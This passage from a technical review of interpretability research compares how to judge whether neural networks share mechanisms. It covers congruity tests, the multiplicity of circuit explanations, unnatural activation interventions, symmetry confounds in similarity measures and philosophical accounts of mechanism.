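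Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs. This improves substantially on invariance, which barely differed between networks that were all nearly always right. But the training forced the networks to match the programs' internal steps, and networks that learn an algorithm without this constraint may have less orderly representations.

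The second case study used ordinary language models and the sentence-completion task in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of various sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence where the names were swapped. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

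These numbers match the earlier findings, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so their representations may be alike for reasons unrelated to this task. A stronger test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one. Two cross-family pairs were also unexpectedly congruent: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small.

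Sun and Toneva also used congruity within a single model, to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted words and symbols. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

### The guarantees

Sun and Toneva support the test with two bounds on the distance between interpretations, which is 0 when their implementations coincide. The upper bound is the sum of the distance d between the two networks' representations, several error terms, and the interpretive compression of each interpretation, which is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. An abstract interpretation that describes many different networks has high compression, so the upper bound is large even when the networks' representations are identical.

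The lower bound is meant to show that different representations imply different interpretations:

distance between interpretations ≥ (d − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (c + 1)

Here Δ is an upper limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs, and c measures how strongly a change in the circuit can change the representations. We assume that linear maps can predict every layer's representation from the output, and the output from every layer's representation, with an error below δ1 for the first network and δ2 for the second.

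Under that assumption, the bound rules nothing out. One can convert the second network's representations into its outputs with an error below δ2, treat those as the first network's outputs with an error below Δ, and convert them into the first network's representations with an error below δ1. The distance d therefore cannot exceed δ1 + δ2 + Δ, as a lemma in the paper's appendix states. This means the numerator is never positive, so the case for congruity depends on the experiments.

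Another of Sun and Toneva's theorems shows that any definition of this kind requires the analyst to choose a level of detail. If any level is allowed, then any two networks with the same outputs share the one-step interpretation "compute the answer", and interpretive equivalence reduces to having the same function. They explain that in the congruity test, the analyst sets the level of detail by choosing which components to change. The verdict therefore depends on the chosen internal interventions, just as a verdict about invariance depends on the chosen changes to the input.

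### Many explanations for one network

Fixing the level of detail still doesn't single out an algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in both directions that researchers commonly use. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations across the 85 circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit.

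Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate programs for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could correspond to each program's intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping those neurons' activations between runs always changed the output as the program implied. They found perfect matches for both programs, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

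Some of these readings conflict less than the totals suggest. For example, a neuron's activation might be the number of its two inputs that equal 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate. Both readings fit but leave out part of what the neuron does, and allowing three values would replace them with one better description. But this would not decide between the 85 circuits, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out either.

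This is a problem for comparing networks, because two teams given copies of the same network could find different algorithms, both valid by the usual standards, and conclude that the copies work differently. A test of shared invariance avoids this error because identical networks always pass it. Congruity lowers the risk because it doesn't require identifying an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is only meant to help people predict and control a network. They also say that large language models might not have the same problem, but that anyone who believes this should explain why the problem would disappear with scale.

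### Interventions that create unnatural states

Evidence about algorithms usually comes from overwriting activations, which can put a network into a state that no input would produce. For example, suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single activations eventually has this effect unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the neurons. The paper also measures three popular kinds of intervention in language models and finds that all three produce activations that differ from the natural ones.

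This is often harmless, for instance when later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it can also produce false confirmation. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a network's score for class A is the sum of three ReLU neurons, and the third never switches on for natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations for a class B input, a standard way to turn one class into the other, raised the score from 0 to 0.5 and changed the prediction to A. Someone testing that difference would hope for this result, but the whole increase came from the third neuron, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A.

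An intervention can also appear to have no side effects until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the altered network switches to a third class when a context signal exceeds 0.75, whereas the unaltered network needs a signal of 1. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training interventions to keep activations close to natural ones with the same meaning, but they have no reliable way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

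Invariance tests can use unnatural inputs too, such as a picture of a cow pasted onto a beach with a visible edge. But the network processes the picture without interference, so all its activations are its response to that picture. People can also tell that the picture is unnatural by looking at it, which they can't do with a list of activations.

### When symmetry changes a representation

Congruity and CKA both depend on comparing representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe a case where such comparisons show differences that don't affect the task. Four ReLU neurons represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. If all four rotate by the same angle φ, the next layer can still recover the represented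 direction exactly, as long as its weights rotate too.

The similarities between representations do change with φ. For test directions 90° apart, the similarity between neighbours is sin φ · cos φ. When φ is 0, each test direction activates a different neuron, so the similarity is 0. When φ is 45°, each test direction activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with each neighbour, so the similarity is 0.5. Sun and Toneva's distance allows any linear map up to a certain size, but it would not remove this difference. The responses in the two codes bend at different points on the circle, and no weighted sum of one code's responses can bend where the other's do.

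The effect fades with more neurons of the same kind. The similarity varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can bring the effect back. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated pictures of a single handwritten Japanese character. The further apart two networks were in their equivalent of φ, the lower their CKA score (a correlation of −0.91), but φ was not clearly related to how well a network reproduced the pictures. This finding applies only to tasks that treat all rotations alike. Ordinary photographs have a right way up, so there may be good reason for a classifier to treat some orientations differently. The researchers also note that someone studying how a task is divided among neurons might want a measure that is sensitive to φ.

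### Does a mechanism need parts?

Researchers who disagree about these definitions often also disagree about what "mechanism" means. Philosophers of science commonly define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Grujičić (2024) applies this definition to image classifiers in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. On this account, a model explains how the brain recognises objects only if its variables correspond to the brain's representations, activities and organisation, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. The explanation can still omit a lot of detail, as "DNA → RNA → protein" omits nearly all the chemistry of protein synthesis but gives the main parts in order.

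By comparison, "this network relies on the background" names a cause (the background) and an effect (the prediction), but nothing in between. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) would not count this as a mechanistic explanation, which must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal process from beginning to end, and be falsifiable. The claim is about the network and is easy to falsify, but it refers to no entities inside the network and does not trace the process that leads from the background to the prediction.

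There is still a good case for calling the claim causal, because it rests on changing the background and observing the effect on the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches is misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism typically begins by describing the phenomenon to be explained. One could go further and treat the network and the process that generates the pictures as a single system, with the shape and the background among its parts. An invariance test then shows which of these two parts affect the prediction. This makes "mechanism" a defensible word for the attributes a network uses, but it still treats the network itself as one undivided part.

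Comparing networks' internals doesn't automatically meet the philosophers' standard either. Grujičić's main argument is about comparisons between networks and brains that, like CKA, test whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The result depends on the similarity measure. If one picture produces activations of 1, 2 and 3, and another produces 2, 4 and 6, the two sets of activations are perfectly correlated, but the Euclidean distance between them is 3.7. Choosing correlation means assuming that the overall strength of the response doesn't matter for recognising objects, and Grujičić finds that researchers have no agreed basis for choosing between measures.

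In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari describe progress as dividing a system into parts and its work into operations, and finding which part performs which operation. They discuss an experiment in which researchers used a network to design pictures that drove chosen sites in a macaque's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum activity. They regard this as a success in prediction and control, but not yet an explanation. By the same standard, high congruity would not establish that two networks share a mechanism, because the test doesn't identify any operations.

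Some of the disagreement is only about naming. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical uses of "mechanistic", a narrow one that requires a causal claim and a broad one that covers any study of a model's internals. They also describe two cultural uses, one for a particular research movement and one for the whole field of interpretability. Lubana and colleagues make causal claims without examining internals, so their usage fits comfortably only in the cultural sense that covers the whole field. What counts as mechanistic interpretability has also changed over time. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and now often counts as part of it.

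Researchers who agree on every test result for the two linear networks with the same output and different hidden layers, but not on whether to call them mechanistically similar, disagree only about a term. However, what people infer from the term can be true or false. A researcher who concludes from the shared invariances that overwriting the first hidden neuron will have the same effect in both networks has made a false prediction.
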